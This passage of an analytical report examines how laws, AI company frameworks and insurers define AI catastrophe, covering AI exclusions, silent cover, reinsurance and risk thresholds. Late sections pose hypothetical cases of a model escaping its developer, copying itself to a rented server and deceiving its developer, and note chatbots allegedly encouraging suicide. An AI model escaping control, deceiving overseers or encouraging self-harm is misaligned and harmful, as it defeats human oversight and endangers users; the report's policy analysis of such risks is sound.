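CSIS objects that under Berkley's wording, a plaintiff's lawyer could remove the defendant's cover just by mentioning AI. Plaintiffs usually have a good reason not to mention it, since it's easier to collect money from an insured defendant, but someone suing over a faulty AI product can hardly leave the AI out. The exclusion that Dubose and Van Houten quote is narrower than the ISO forms in one respect, because it applies only if the policyholder used the AI. It would not affect the hospital that had never used it.

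Definitions of AI in these exclusions vary widely. One insurer's definition includes any machine-based system that generates predictions, content or decisions from input data, according to ProgramBusiness' *AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Draw Scrutiny as Litigation Expands*. A spreadsheet that forecasts next month's sales might meet this definition. The Insurer (2025) found that Frederick Mutual had defined AI circularly, as "anything that uses artificial intelligence".

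Insurers call the broadest AI exclusions "absolute", and have added them to policies that protect company directors and those that cover employment disputes. Fenwick's *The End of 'Silent AI'?* explains that cover has usually depended on the legal nature of a claim, not on the technology involved. If a company rejects a job applicant because of her age, an employment policy would normally cover the claim whether a manager or a computer program made the decision. With an absolute exclusion, the policy would cover the claim only if a manager made the decision.

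### Which insurers have adopted them

More than 60 insurance groups filed to use AI exclusions in 2026, mostly with the ISO forms, and state regulators have approved more than 80% of the requests. CSIS lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax among the insurers filing exclusions. Trout and colleagues add Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance.

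An insurer that files an exclusion can use it but may never do so. AIG, for example, has said it has no current plans to use its own. Nobody seems to know how many policies now contain an AI exclusion, because each state sees only its own filings. Verisk confirmed in July 2026 that ISO was also working on exclusions for AI agents.

### "Silent" cover

A policy that neither mentions AI nor excludes it provides what insurers call silent cover. Before the restaurant's insurer added an exclusion, its general liability policy would probably have paid for the allergic reaction, because it covered injuries to customers and made no exception for chatbots. The insurer would have covered the risk from the chatbot without charging for it, and perhaps wouldn't have known the restaurant used one.

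Trout and colleagues estimate that, as of March 2026, more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover. Lockton Re, a reinsurance broker, similarly found in February 2026 that, in general liability, insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

Silent cover also leaves customers unsure what they are insured against. Many cyber policies refer to the acts of a "user". CSIS notes that if "user" means an employee or a contractor, the policy may not cover damage by an AI agent that exceeds its instructions.

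Lloyd's of London dealt with the same problem for cyberattacks by requiring its insurers, in stages from 2020, to state whether each policy covered them. CSIS, like Trout and colleagues, wants a similar deadline for AI. This would probably lead to more exclusions at first, but businesses would know when they had no cover and could look for some.

### Policies written for AI failures

A small market for AI insurance already exists. Its policies pay for specific failures or legal claims, and none of the triggers below requires a catastrophe.

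| Seller | What the policy covers |
|---|---|
| Munich Re | A model performs worse than a level agreed in advance |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output or breaches of regulations |
| Testudo | Legal claims over a customer's use of generative AI |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Failures of AI agents that meet AIUC's own safety standard |
| AXA XL | Data poisoning, infringement of usage rights or breaches of the EU AI Act, for companies with their own models |

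Munich Re's trigger is the easiest to check. If a lender and its insurer agreed on a maximum error rate of 2% for a mortgage-screening tool, and the rate rose to 5%, the policy would cover the resulting loss. Nobody would have to decide whether the tool was dangerous or the failure was large enough to matter to the public.

Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer and AIUC up to $50 million, which is only 5% of the $1 billion property damage threshold in the US state laws. Some additions to ordinary policies cover much less. QBE covers fines under the EU AI Act up to 2.5% of a policy's limit, according to Tom's Hardware, so a $10 million policy would pay at most $250,000 toward those fines.

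Even the largest developers can't buy $1 billion of cover. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion from its own funds to settle a lawsuit over pirated books used in training. That loss exceeds $1 billion, but it would not be a catastrophe under SB 53 because copying books for training is not one of the causes of harm the law covers.

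Customers can't usually recover much from the developers either. OpenAI's standard business terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. A company that paid $60,000 for the year and lost $5 million because of a faulty model could recover at most $60,000. Copyright claims are an exception, since OpenAI and several other developers have promised to protect customers against them.

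Trout and colleagues think insurers could offer cover in the billions by 2030 if they share data and agree on standards. That would be a large increase in four years, whereas cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature.

### One fault, thousands of claims

Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company's AI agent. But he said it can't afford a mistake by an AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses at once.

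If two insurers each sell 10,000 policies, and each policy has a 1% chance per year of a $1 million claim, both expect to pay an average of $100 million a year. This is true even if the first insurer's customers use unrelated systems, while the second's all depend on one model and suffer from the same faults.

| | Unrelated systems | One shared model |
|---|---|---|
| Average claims per year | $100 million | $100 million |
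| A typical year | About $100 million | Nothing |
| A 1-in-200 year | Just under $130 million | $10 billion |

Regulators typically require insurers to hold enough capital to cover losses in a 1-in-200 year. The second insurer would need nearly 80 times as much capital as the first to cover the same average loss, and few customers would pay premiums high enough to justify holding it.

Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, account for more than 80% of the business market for foundation models, but their customers use the models for different things. A fault that produces false medical diagnoses might not affect a retailer that uses the same model to write advertisements.

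AI and cyber risk differ less in this respect than CSIS suggests. CSIS argues that AI is worse because a breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others that run the same software. But it also cites the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, in which one faulty update disabled computers at many companies, and NotPetya also spread from a single program.

Insurers have several ways to limit their exposure to a shared fault:

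- **Excluding failures of the underlying model.** Trout and colleagues consider this the most workable approach today. But an insurer would need detailed logs to show that an error came from the developer's model and not from the customer's own changes.
- **Excluding widespread events.** Chubb has agreed to cover some AI incidents but not those that could affect many customers at once, according to Tom's Hardware. It was already offering a "Widespread Event Endorsement" for cyber policies in 2021, as a product summary from Chubb (2021) shows.
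- **Specifying which losses count as one.** A policy could state, for example, whether similar errors caused by one bad dataset are a single loss.

Whether losses count as one or many can matter as much for a policy as for a reinsurance treaty. If a legal research tool invents court cases in 40 lawsuits, and each mistake costs a law firm $500,000, the firm loses $20 million. A policy with a $100,000 deductible and a $1 million limit per loss would pay $1 million if the mistakes counted as one loss, or $16 million if they counted as 40 and the policy had no overall limit.

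Chubb's approach comes closest to a definition of catastrophe, because it depends on how far the harm spreads, and it most directly addresses what insurers fear. An exclusion for all generative AI also removes coverage for the shared fault, but it removes coverage for the claim by the restaurant's allergic customer too, which any insurer could afford.

### CyberCube's six kinds of AI event

CyberCube, which sells risk analysis to insurers, has tried to work out what an AI catastrophe would look like. Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, in *AI Catastrophe Risk*, first checked whether AI losses fit the company's existing model of cyber catastrophes. They found that many do, but that AI can also cause harm without an attacker or a malfunction. They then sorted AI losses into six "event families":

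| Event family | Example |
|---|---|
| Legal problems with a model's design or data | Anthropic's $1.5 billion copyright settlement |
| False or harmful output that a person then uses | Deloitte's partial refund to the Australian government for a report with invented citations |
| Bad decisions by an automated system | An Air Canada chatbot's offer of a refund that did not exist |
| Physical harm | A fatal crash involving Tesla's driver assistance, which led to a $243 million verdict |
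| Deliberate exploitation | Criminals' use of deepfakes to steal about $25.6 million from the engineering firm Arup |
| Failure or withdrawal of a shared AI service | Anthropic's withdrawal of its Fable 5 model three days after release, under US government pressure |

The hospital attack would fall under deliberate exploitation. Laux and colleagues consider failures of a shared service among the most likely to affect many companies at once, potentially every user of a model. The Fable 5 case shows that a government order can also leave customers without a model they rely on, even when there is no technical fault.

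The CyberCube report sets no threshold for a catastrophe and doesn't estimate losses or their probability. Its main practical tool is a blank grid on which an insurer marks whether each of 11 types of insurance covers, excludes or doesn't mention each event family. The grid is a useful start, but an insurer can't use it to calculate how much capital it needs. Laux and colleagues also point out that an insurer can scan a company's systems from outside and learn that the company uses Claude, but can't easily tell what for.

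### Is AI insurable at all?

The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI in October 2025 against nine traditional criteria for whether a risk is insurable. CSIS reports that AI failed three, raised significant problems on five and passed one. CSIS's detailed discussion lists the three failures as the maximum possible loss, the average loss and insurers' lack of information about their customers, but its summary lists the frequency of losses instead of the average loss.

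The average loss is hard to estimate because AI losses vary so much. Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline 812 Canadian dollars, while Anthropic's settlement cost more than a million times as much.

The Geneva Association also surveyed 600 people who buy insurance for companies in six countries. More than 90% said they needed cover for generative AI, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. People often don't buy what they say they would pay for, so actual sales will be better evidence of demand.

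CSIS also reproduced a chart, adapted from Aon's work, that compares 14 AI risks with eight types of insurance. The chart marks 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. That count overstates the gap in coverage, because a business needs only one policy to cover each risk, and employment insurance, for example, isn't expected to cover a data breach. CSIS nonetheless treats the chart as showing that insurers are retreating.

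Gallagher Re, another reinsurance broker, used lawsuit data from Testudo. Testudo's database contains more than 700 US lawsuits over generative AI from 2020 to 2025, according to P&C Insurance Executive Intelligence. The largest categories were patent infringement (11.9%), copyright infringement (11.2%) and injury from privacy violations (10.2%). These are mostly familiar kinds of dispute, which suggests that insurers' losses so far have little to do with catastrophes. In a June 2026 analysis, Gallagher Re concluded that insurers can't properly evaluate the most advanced models, because developers restrict access to some and public tests have become too easy.

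Most of this research comes from organizations with a commercial interest in the subject. AIUC, which employs Trout, sells AI insurance and certification, and two of its founders previously worked at Anthropic and METR, according to Fortune (2025). Trout's co-authors include employees of Aon and QBE. Testudo sells AI insurance and launched its product in partnership with Gallagher Re and MIT. Lockton Re, which worked with Armilla, earns money by arranging reinsurance. Fathom, a nonprofit, sponsored the CSIS paper, which recommends a system of independent verifiers that Fathom developed.

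These interests are a reason to treat warnings about gaps in cover with some caution, though they don't make the research wrong. Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, two insurance law scholars whom CSIS cites, argued in May 2026 that worries about insuring AI "will prove to be either exaggerated or unwarranted". They noted that insurers were already paying some AI claims under existing policies.

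### Proposals for a government backstop

Trout and colleagues use "catastrophic" for losses of roughly hundreds of millions of dollars or more. They expect private insurers to cope with losses up to the low tens of billions, though with some strain. As a rule of thumb, they call losses above $50 billion "societal-scale" and consider them almost uninsurable without government help.

On this scale, a $1 billion loss, the threshold in SB 53, is an ordinary insurance catastrophe, well within what the industry as a whole could pay. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm, hundreds of billions of dollars, is far more than the industry could pay.

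Several proposals would have the US government cover the largest losses, but none has a complete trigger:

| Proposal | Who pays first | Trigger for public money |
|---|---|---|
| CSIS | Each company's own cover, then an industry pool | Left open |
| Trout and colleagues | Private insurers, then a mutual insurer owned by AI developers, with help from catastrophe bonds | No formal trigger, but the $50 billion rule of thumb suggests a scale |

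*Government-Backed Insurance for Artificial Intelligence Technologies* also proposes a scheme like the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear accidents, mainly to ensure that victims receive compensation.

CSIS wants Congress to prepare a backstop now but wait for better data on AI incidents before putting it into effect. It says the law should specify in advance what kind of model failure counts, how large the total losses must be and which official certifies the event. It doesn't suggest a loss figure or define the failure. This is a serious omission, because CSIS warns that disputes over an unclear trigger could take up the program's first decade.

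The kinds of failure the law covers would matter as much as the amount. If it covered only defects in a model, it might exclude the hospital attack, in which the model worked as the criminals wanted. It might also exclude losses from a government order to withdraw a model, even if thousands of businesses lost income.

CSIS says Trout and colleagues propose about $500 million of private cover and an industry pool in the low tens of billions. But the figures in their report, about $500 million and $13 billion, describe the nuclear system, and their diagram for AI is only illustrative. If Congress copied the nuclear figures for AI, the government would pay nothing for the hospital attack. In a $20 billion AI disaster, private insurers would pay $500 million, the industry $13 billion and the government the remaining $6.5 billion.

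The main objection to a backstop is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the damage. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that the federal terrorism program has had this effect and call it a "straight subsidy".

A $100 million safeguard that lowered the chance of a $40 billion disaster by one percentage point would prevent $400 million in expected losses, so a developer that had to pay for the whole disaster would buy it. If the government paid everything above $500 million, the safeguard would save the developer only $5 million on average, and the developer probably wouldn't buy it. If an industry pool paid the next $13 billion before the government paid anything, the safeguard would save developers and their insurers a combined $135 million on average. Other developers would then have a reason to insist on the safeguard, although the developer itself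 might still prefer not to pay for it.

However, even without a formal backstop, developers don't bear the full cost of a disaster. A company with $10 billion in assets can't pay $40 billion in damages, and the government would probably help the victims. Trout and colleagues argue that a formal backstop would at least let the government demand something in return, such as security measures or premiums. If safer developers paid lower premiums, a backstop could encourage more care than the current arrangement.

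## How high are these thresholds compared with those in other fields?

California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion are far below what researchers have called a global catastrophe, but far above the standard in aviation, where two deaths are enough to count as catastrophic. OpenAI's threshold for severe harm is much higher than California's, but the number of deaths it specifies would still be too low for a global catastrophe.

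Dividing each definition's damage figure by its number of people shows how its two thresholds compare. Where the wording is vague, the table uses the lowest number that fits, such as 2,000 for "thousands".

| Definition | People | Damage | Damage per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and the current New York and Illinois laws | 50 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $20 million |
| First RAISE text | 100 killed or seriously injured | $1 billion | $10 million |
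| OpenAI's compliance framework | 50 killed | $1 billion | $20 million |
| OpenAI's severe harm | 2,000 killed or gravely injured | $200 billion | $100 million |
| UK National Risk Register | 1,000 killed | £20 billion | £20 million |

None of these documents states a value per person, and their writers may never have calculated one. The ratio only shows how much damage counts the same as one casualty under a definition. The higher the ratio, the harder the damage threshold is to reach compared with the casualty threshold.

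OpenAI's ratio for severe harm is especially uncertain. If "thousands" means nearly 10,000 people and "hundreds of billions" means $200 billion, the ratio falls to about $20 million, the same as California's. If the terms mean 2,000 people and nearly $1 trillion, it rises to almost $500 million.

### The value of a statistical life

US agencies use the "value of a statistical life" to decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. It reflects what people would pay to avoid small risks. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to avoid a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent one expected death. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021) currently sets the value at $14.2 million for analyses with a base year of 2025.

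At the department's $14.2 million per death, 50 deaths are equivalent to $710 million in damage, which is less than SB 53's damage threshold. SB 53 therefore gives deaths somewhat more weight, relative to property, than the department does. New York's first text gave them less weight, because 100 deaths are equivalent to $1.42 billion, which is more than its damage threshold. OpenAI's definition of severe harm gives them much more weight, because 2,000 deaths are equivalent to $28.4 billion, about a seventh of its $200 billion damage threshold.

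The state laws also count serious injuries, which lowers their threshold for harm to people even further. SB 53 counts 50 serious injuries the same as 50 deaths, but if an analyst valued a serious injury at a tenth of a death, those injuries would be equivalent to $71 million.

These comparisons depend on the country. British regulators valued preventing a death at only about £1.65 million in 2008, according to HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, a since-withdrawn document for chemical sites. At that value, $1 billion in damage would be equivalent to several hundred deaths.

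Putting deaths and damage on one scale also reveals a flaw in SB 53. An incident with 45 deaths and $900 million in damage meets neither threshold, although its total harm is equivalent to about $1.54 billion. An incident with 51 deaths and no damage does less than half as much harm but qualifies. Legislators could fix this without putting a dollar value on life. They could express deaths and damage as percentages of their thresholds, add the two, and count any incident with a total above 100%. The first incident would total 180%, because its deaths and damage are each 90% of their thresholds.

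### The gap between OpenAI's two thresholds

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold for severe harm than the company's compliance framework does. The number of people is at least 40 times as high (2,000 against 50), and the amount of damage is 200 times as high ($200 billion against $1 billion).

The gap between OpenAI's two casualty thresholds is smaller than it looks, because the Preparedness Framework counts both deaths and grave injuries, while the summary definition in OpenAI's compliance framework counts only deaths. An attack that killed 500 people and gravely injured 1,500 would just reach the Preparedness Framework's threshold of 2,000 casualties, but its death toll would be only ten times the compliance framework's threshold of 50.

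The gap for damage is also somewhat overstated, because only the higher threshold includes losses such as lost sales.

### Billion-dollar weather disasters

In 2025, the United States had 23 weather and climate disasters that each cost at least $1 billion, according to *2025 in review* by Climate Central, a nonprofit that took over the federal government's database of these disasters that year. It counts 28 for 2023 and 27 for 2024, compared with an average of nine a year since 1980.

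The 2025 disasters cost $115 billion and killed 276 people, an average of $5 billion and 12 deaths each. On average, they therefore cost five times SB 53's damage threshold but killed far fewer than 50 people. A nerve agent attack could easily do the reverse, killing hundreds of people while damaging little property. A definition needs both thresholds to cover both kinds of disaster. (The comparison is rough, because Climate Central counts costs other than property damage and its death toll leaves out injuries.)

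OpenAI's $200 billion threshold is more than the combined cost of all 23 disasters, and about three times the average yearly total since 1980. The costliest year was 2017, when disasters such as hurricanes, fires and floods cost $405.2 billion, according to ASIS, an association of security professionals. A single incident would have to do about half that much damage to reach OpenAI's threshold.

A $1 billion AI incident would be worth investigating even if the country could easily afford the loss, because the developer can change the model or withdraw it. Nobody can do that with a hurricane, so the frequency of $1 billion storms doesn't prove that California's threshold is too low.

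### Global catastrophes

*Global Catastrophic Risks*, a 2008 book edited by the philosopher Nick Bostrom and the astronomer Milan Ćirković, covers disasters that could affect the whole world. The Future of Humanity Institute's web page for the book gives rough bounds for what counts as a global catastrophe. A disaster that killed 10,000 people or did $10 billion of damage would be too small to count. One that killed 10 million people or cost $10 trillion would count, even if some region escaped unharmed. The exact threshold between those points is deliberately left open.

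California's threshold of 50 people is 1/200 of the 10,000 deaths that the book's editors considered too few. OpenAI's threshold of 2,000 people is also below that number, but its $200 billion in damage falls between the book's two bounds. Of the AI companies' thresholds, Anthropic's for novel weapons is closest to the upper bound, because it uses COVID-19 as its comparison.

Both of the book's bounds work out at $1 million per death, a twentieth of California's ratio. A lower figure makes some sense for a global definition because average incomes are much lower worldwide than in the United States, but the editors may just have chosen round numbers.

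The Future of Humanity Institute also notes that much of the damage from many disasters comes from their later effects on social order. Counting only the first deaths could therefore understate a disaster. If an attack on banks killed nobody directly but led to months of riots and shortages, SB 53's single-incident rule would make it hard to say which later deaths counted.

### Aviation: two deaths and a probability

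In aviation, "catastrophic" describes a failure that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. The US aviation regulator sets out the definition in the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), along with how often each class of failure may occur:

| Class of failure | Example of its effect on people | Highest acceptable probability per flight-hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Physical discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 |
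| Major | Physical distress, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious injury or death of a few people other than the crew | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths | About 1 in 1 billion |

Each class must be about 100 times rarer than the one before. The threshold for "catastrophic" can be low because the word triggers a design requirement rather than a public emergency. Manufacturers must also show that no single failure, however unlikely, could be catastrophic.

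According to the International Federation of Airworthiness, regulators derived the one-in-a-billion figure from accident rates. Faults in aircraft systems caused roughly four accidents per 10 million flight-hours, and regulators wanted fewer than one. They assumed that about 100 possible failures in a large aircraft could each cause a fatal accident. Dividing one accident per 10 million hours among 100 failures gives one per billion hours for each.

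A regulator could not yet repeat this calculation for AI, because there is no comparable record of AI accidents. Even in aviation, the FAA uses the numbers to supplement engineers' judgment. But the format would be useful even with rough estimates, because SB 53 sets no acceptable probability for a catastrophic risk.

### Larger accidents must be rarer

In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's industrial safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, said that the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a chemical plant or similar site is intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. The match with California's figure of 50 is probably a coincidence.

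HSE developed the limit with "FN-curves", graphs that show how often accidents kill at least a given number of people. Its later guidance for chemical sites extended the limit to other death tolls by assuming that an accident with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. This gives the following limits:

| Deaths in one accident | Highest tolerable frequency |
|---|---|
| 50 or more | 1 in 5,000 a year |
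| 500 or more | 1 in 50,000 a year |
| 2,000 or more | 1 in 200,000 a year |
| 10,000 or more | 1 in 1 million a year |

An AI model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing 10,000 deaths in a year would exceed the last limit by a factor of 1,000. SB 53 would treat that risk as catastrophic if it met the law's other conditions. It might treat a 1 in 1,000 chance of 51 deaths the same way, whereas the British limits distinguish between the two risks.

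The limits come from a judgment about one group of industrial sites, at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers decided that the risk was just tolerable after improvements. HSE warns that the limits may not suit very different dangers, such as a burst dam, and AI differs even more from those industrial sites. The limits also apply to one site at a time, so they don't cover the combined risk from many. If 20 AI models each had a 1 in 5,000 chance a year of causing such an accident, the chance of at least one in a year would be about 1 in 250.

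In principle, British law requires companies to keep reducing a risk even when it is below the limit, until further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. That is stricter than the FRONTIER Act's test, which does not require every worthwhile precaution. In practice, however, HSE's withdrawn guidance left improvements voluntary when the only concern was the total number of people at risk rather than the danger to any one person.

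The framework is old but not abandoned. HSE (2025) was moving it to new web pages and did not intend to change its principles.

### How inflation lowers a dollar threshold

SB 53's $1 billion does not rise with prices, so the threshold falls a little every year in real terms. US consumer prices rose 3.4% in the 12 months to July 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If they kept rising at that rate for ten years, they would be about 40% higher:

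1.034^10 ≈ 1.40

$1 billion ÷ 1.40 ≈ $716 million

In 2036, $1 billion would therefore buy what $716 million buys now. An attack that destroyed $750 million of equipment today would fall below the threshold, but destroying the same equipment in 2036 would cause about $1.05 billion in damage and exceed it. To preserve the threshold's real value, legislators would have to raise it to about $1.4 billion.

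Inflation can also be faster than that. Annual rates from the Bureau of Labor Statistics imply that prices rose about 30% from June 2020 to June 2026. A $1 billion threshold set in June 2020 would have lost almost a quarter of its real value by June 2026.

SB 53's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion in damage work out to $20 million per person. Inflation reduces the real value of the $1 billion but doesn't affect the 50-person threshold, so it also changes how much weight the law gives deaths relative to property damage. The Department of Transportation's value of a statistical life rose from $9.6 million in 2015 to $14.2 million in 2025, because incomes grew as well as prices. At that pace, it would reach $20 million around 2034, and SB 53 would no longer give deaths more weight than the department does.

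A law could easily adjust its threshold for inflation each year. Climate Central's *U.S. Billion-Dollar Weather and Climate Disasters* does the equivalent by converting all costs to 2026 dollars, so a storm in 1985 has to meet the same real threshold as one today. The $25 million threshold for a US insurance catastrophe has not changed in more than 20 years, which suggests that a law's threshold won't be updated unless the law requires it.

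### Should thresholds be low or high?

The main advantage of a low threshold is that it covers smaller incidents that can warn of larger ones. If AI disasters followed the slope of the British limits, incidents with at least 50 deaths would be 40 times as common as those with at least 2,000. Regulators who investigated the smaller ones would have many chances to find a dangerous weakness before it killed thousands. But AI disasters may not follow that slope. An engineered pathogen could kill millions of people the first time anyone released it.

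OpenAI sets a high threshold because it helps people concentrate on the worst dangers. The Future of Humanity Institute similarly argues for studying global catastrophes together because attention is scarce and prevention is costly, so people have to compare risks before deciding where to put their effort.

Aviation regulators use several thresholds, with stricter requirements for worse failures. AI laws could do the same. California could keep 50 people as the threshold for publishing a plan and add a second threshold at, say, 5,000, above which a developer would need an outside review of its safeguards before release. Thresholds can also vary with the cost of acting. HSE applies stricter criteria to new housing near a chemical plant than to existing housing, because refusing permission is much cheaper than making an existing site safer. By the same reasoning, lawmakers could set a lower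 threshold for a model still in development than for one that thousands of businesses already depend on.

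## Would the same event count under every definition?

An event can exceed a harm threshold several times over and still not count, because of how it happened, who directed it or which model was involved. Consider three invented events, each with a model that used more than 10^26 operations in training and was on sale in the EU:

- An AI agent attacks 5,000 firms over three weeks and chooses its targets without human supervision. It damages no equipment, but the firms lose $3 billion in business.
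- A fault in a model that runs bookkeeping software leads to errors at 40,000 small businesses. They lose an average of $50,000 each, or $2 billion in total.
- A model escapes its developer's control, copies itself to a rented server and runs there for six days without harming anyone.

| | Autonomous cyberattack | Bookkeeping fault | Escaped model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not: lost business is probably not property | No: a fault is not a listed pathway | Not a reportable incident, unless the model deceived its developer |
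| EU law | Yes: the Code of Practice lists large-scale cyberattacks | Possibly: older models might pose the same risk | Yes as a risk, but a reportable incident only if it involved a security breach |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No: far below hundreds of billions of dollars | No: far below hundreds of billions of dollars | No: no casualties or damage |
| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy | Probably not: no threat to global systems | No: no threat to global systems | No, but it is evidence about a capability threshold |
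| Standard AI exclusion | No effect on the firms' own losses | Applies only if the errors damaged property | Nothing to exclude |
| Catastrophe treaty | Depends on the hours clause | Depends on whether it groups losses by event or by cause | Nothing to pay |

Under SB 53, whether the cyberattack qualifies depends on what counts as "property". It meets the other main conditions, since the agent acts without human oversight and one coordinated attack is probably a single incident. If the agent had instead destroyed $1.1 billion of equipment, the attack would qualify, even though the loss would be little more than a third as large.

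Insurers routinely estimate the value of lost business, and PCS includes insured business interruption when it adds up the cost of a catastrophe. Legislators could still argue that property is easier to value, because an invoice shows what a server cost, while valuing lost business requires a guess about what the firm would have earned.

In its compliance framework, OpenAI refers to "$1 billion of property damages or losses". If "losses" means losses of any kind, the cyberattack exceeds that threshold. The attack would have to cost about 67 times as much to reach the threshold in the company's Preparedness Framework.

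The bookkeeping fault doesn't meet SB 53's pathway condition because the model makes mistakes but doesn't help with a weapon, commit a crime or evade control. The drafters could reasonably reply that customers can already sue over faulty software, and that bookkeeping errors are weak evidence of whether a model could cause mass deaths.

SB 53 doesn't require the escaped model's developer to report the escape if nobody was hurt and the model didn't deceive the company. But the developer would have to consider the risk of a more harmful escape in its next assessment, because evading control is one of the law's pathways to catastrophic risk and, after a real escape, the developer could hardly claim that such an event was unforeseeable.

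Anthropic has a capability threshold for misaligned systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets. A system crosses it if it could plausibly carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. A model that escaped to a rented server might not have such access, but its escape would be evidence that similar models inside the company could act covertly.

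The 5,000 firms would claim for their own lost income on cyber or property policies. The standard insurance exclusions would not affect those claims, because they change liability policies, which pay for harm to other people. Liability insurance matters more for the bookkeeping fault, since customers might sue the software company. But a general liability policy doesn't normally cover purely financial losses, so the company would lose more cover from an "absolute" AI exclusion in its professional liability policy than from a standard exclusion in its general one.

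Suppose one insurer covers 200 of the attacked firms and pays each $600,000, or $120 million in total. If the attack is one event, a reinsurance treaty with a $50 million retention and a $50 million limit pays the insurer $50 million. If the treaty limits each event to 168 hours and the agent reached the firms at an even rate over the three weeks, the attack counts as three events of $40 million each, all below the retention, and the treaty pays nothing.

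### The Binance theft and human oversight

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (2026). The loss is more than six times SB 53's damage threshold, which probably covers cryptocurrency as intangible property.

Theft is also one of the crimes SB 53 lists, but it counts only if a model commits it with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Futurism reported in November that Binance's investigation described months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. People seem to have directed the operation, so the theft probably doesn't qualify.

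A lawyer could dispute that conclusion in two ways. SB 53 doesn't specify whose oversight matters, so the lawyer could argue that if the hijacked tool acted without Binance's knowledge, perhaps nobody with a right to supervise it was doing so. But the hackers were human, and their supervision would be meaningful in the ordinary sense of the word. The lawyer could also cite the pathway for a model that evades the control of its "user". But Binance lost control of its tool only because hackers took it over, and it would be a stretch to call that evasion by the model.

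It's also unclear how much AI contributed. The security executive Ori Segal argued in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools* (2026) that Binance's AI tool was the only new element and that the other steps needed no AI. The tool could still have made a material contribution if the hackers could not have completed the theft without it.

The Code of Practice covers models that enable large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, whether or not people direct them, so a signatory would have to consider attacks of this kind. The Binance theft was about 3% of the damage needed for severe harm under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The loss was 25 times PCS's threshold of $250 million, but even if Binance had insured all of it, the theft probably wouldn't count as a cyber catastrophe under PCS's definition, which requires an event to affect more than one insured customer.

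The drafters' best reply is that hacking and theft are already crimes, and police can pursue the people who commit them. New rules are more necessary when no human commits the crime. The libertarian Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* also supports the law's narrow scope and its focus on demonstrated risks rather than hypothetical harms.

But making a nerve agent is also a crime, and SB 53 covers a model's help with that. Human-directed cyberattacks have already cost billions of dollars and escaped models so far have not, so a focus on demonstrated risks would favor including the cyberattacks over escaped models.

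A narrow definition would also make more sense if the law imposed heavy duties. ARI, a group that advocates AI regulation, points out that SB 53 doesn't require a company to mitigate a catastrophic risk it has identified. Adding human-directed cyberattacks to the definition would therefore require little more of developers than extra planning and disclosure. Political pressure may explain the narrow wording better than the drafters' reply does, since Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that technology industry lobbying had weakened the bill.

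### Chatbot deaths and the single-incident rule

Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14, 2026, after Florida sued in June. Tech Policy Press reported in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) that the complaints accuse ChatGPT of encouraging delusions, giving dangerous medical advice, and assisting or failing to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits. It says it has built "industry-leading age-specific protections". The courts have not yet decided whether the allegations are true.

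Suppose 60 people killed themselves in one year after a model encouraged them to. The total exceeds SB 53's threshold of 50, but the deaths happened in 60 homes after separate conversations, so they would probably count as 60 incidents with one death each. If all 60 deaths followed a software update that made the model much more likely to encourage suicide, a lawyer could argue that the update was the single incident. The argument would be weaker if the model had always been that likely to encourage suicide.

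Dropping the single-incident rule would not be enough to bring these deaths into SB 53's definition, because they would also have to happen in one of the ways the law lists. One of these involves an AI acting without human supervision, as a chatbot usually does when it talks to people, but the crimes listed are murder, assault, extortion and theft. California treats encouraging a suicide as a separate crime, which is not on the list.

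A developer might have to report one such death as a critical safety incident, though this is unlikely. SB 53 requires a report if "loss of control" of a frontier model causes a death, but it doesn't define loss of control. A chatbot that encourages suicide against its developer's instructions is in one sense out of control, but most people would reserve the phrase for a model that resists correction or escapes.

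One death counts as a serious incident under the EU AI Act, even if the model led to it only indirectly. One death can also trigger an insurance policy's AI exclusion, since the standard form excludes bodily injury arising out of generative AI. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't require the deaths to come from a single incident, but 60 deaths are far below its threshold of thousands.

The drafters could defend the single-incident rule by pointing to how many people use these products. If a model has 600 million users and contributes to the death or serious injury of one in 10 million of them each year, the annual total is 60. Without the rule, almost any popular product might eventually exceed the threshold, and the law would become a general product-safety law. The drafters could add that courts already deal with individual deaths. The attorneys general could sue without showing that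 50 people had died at once.

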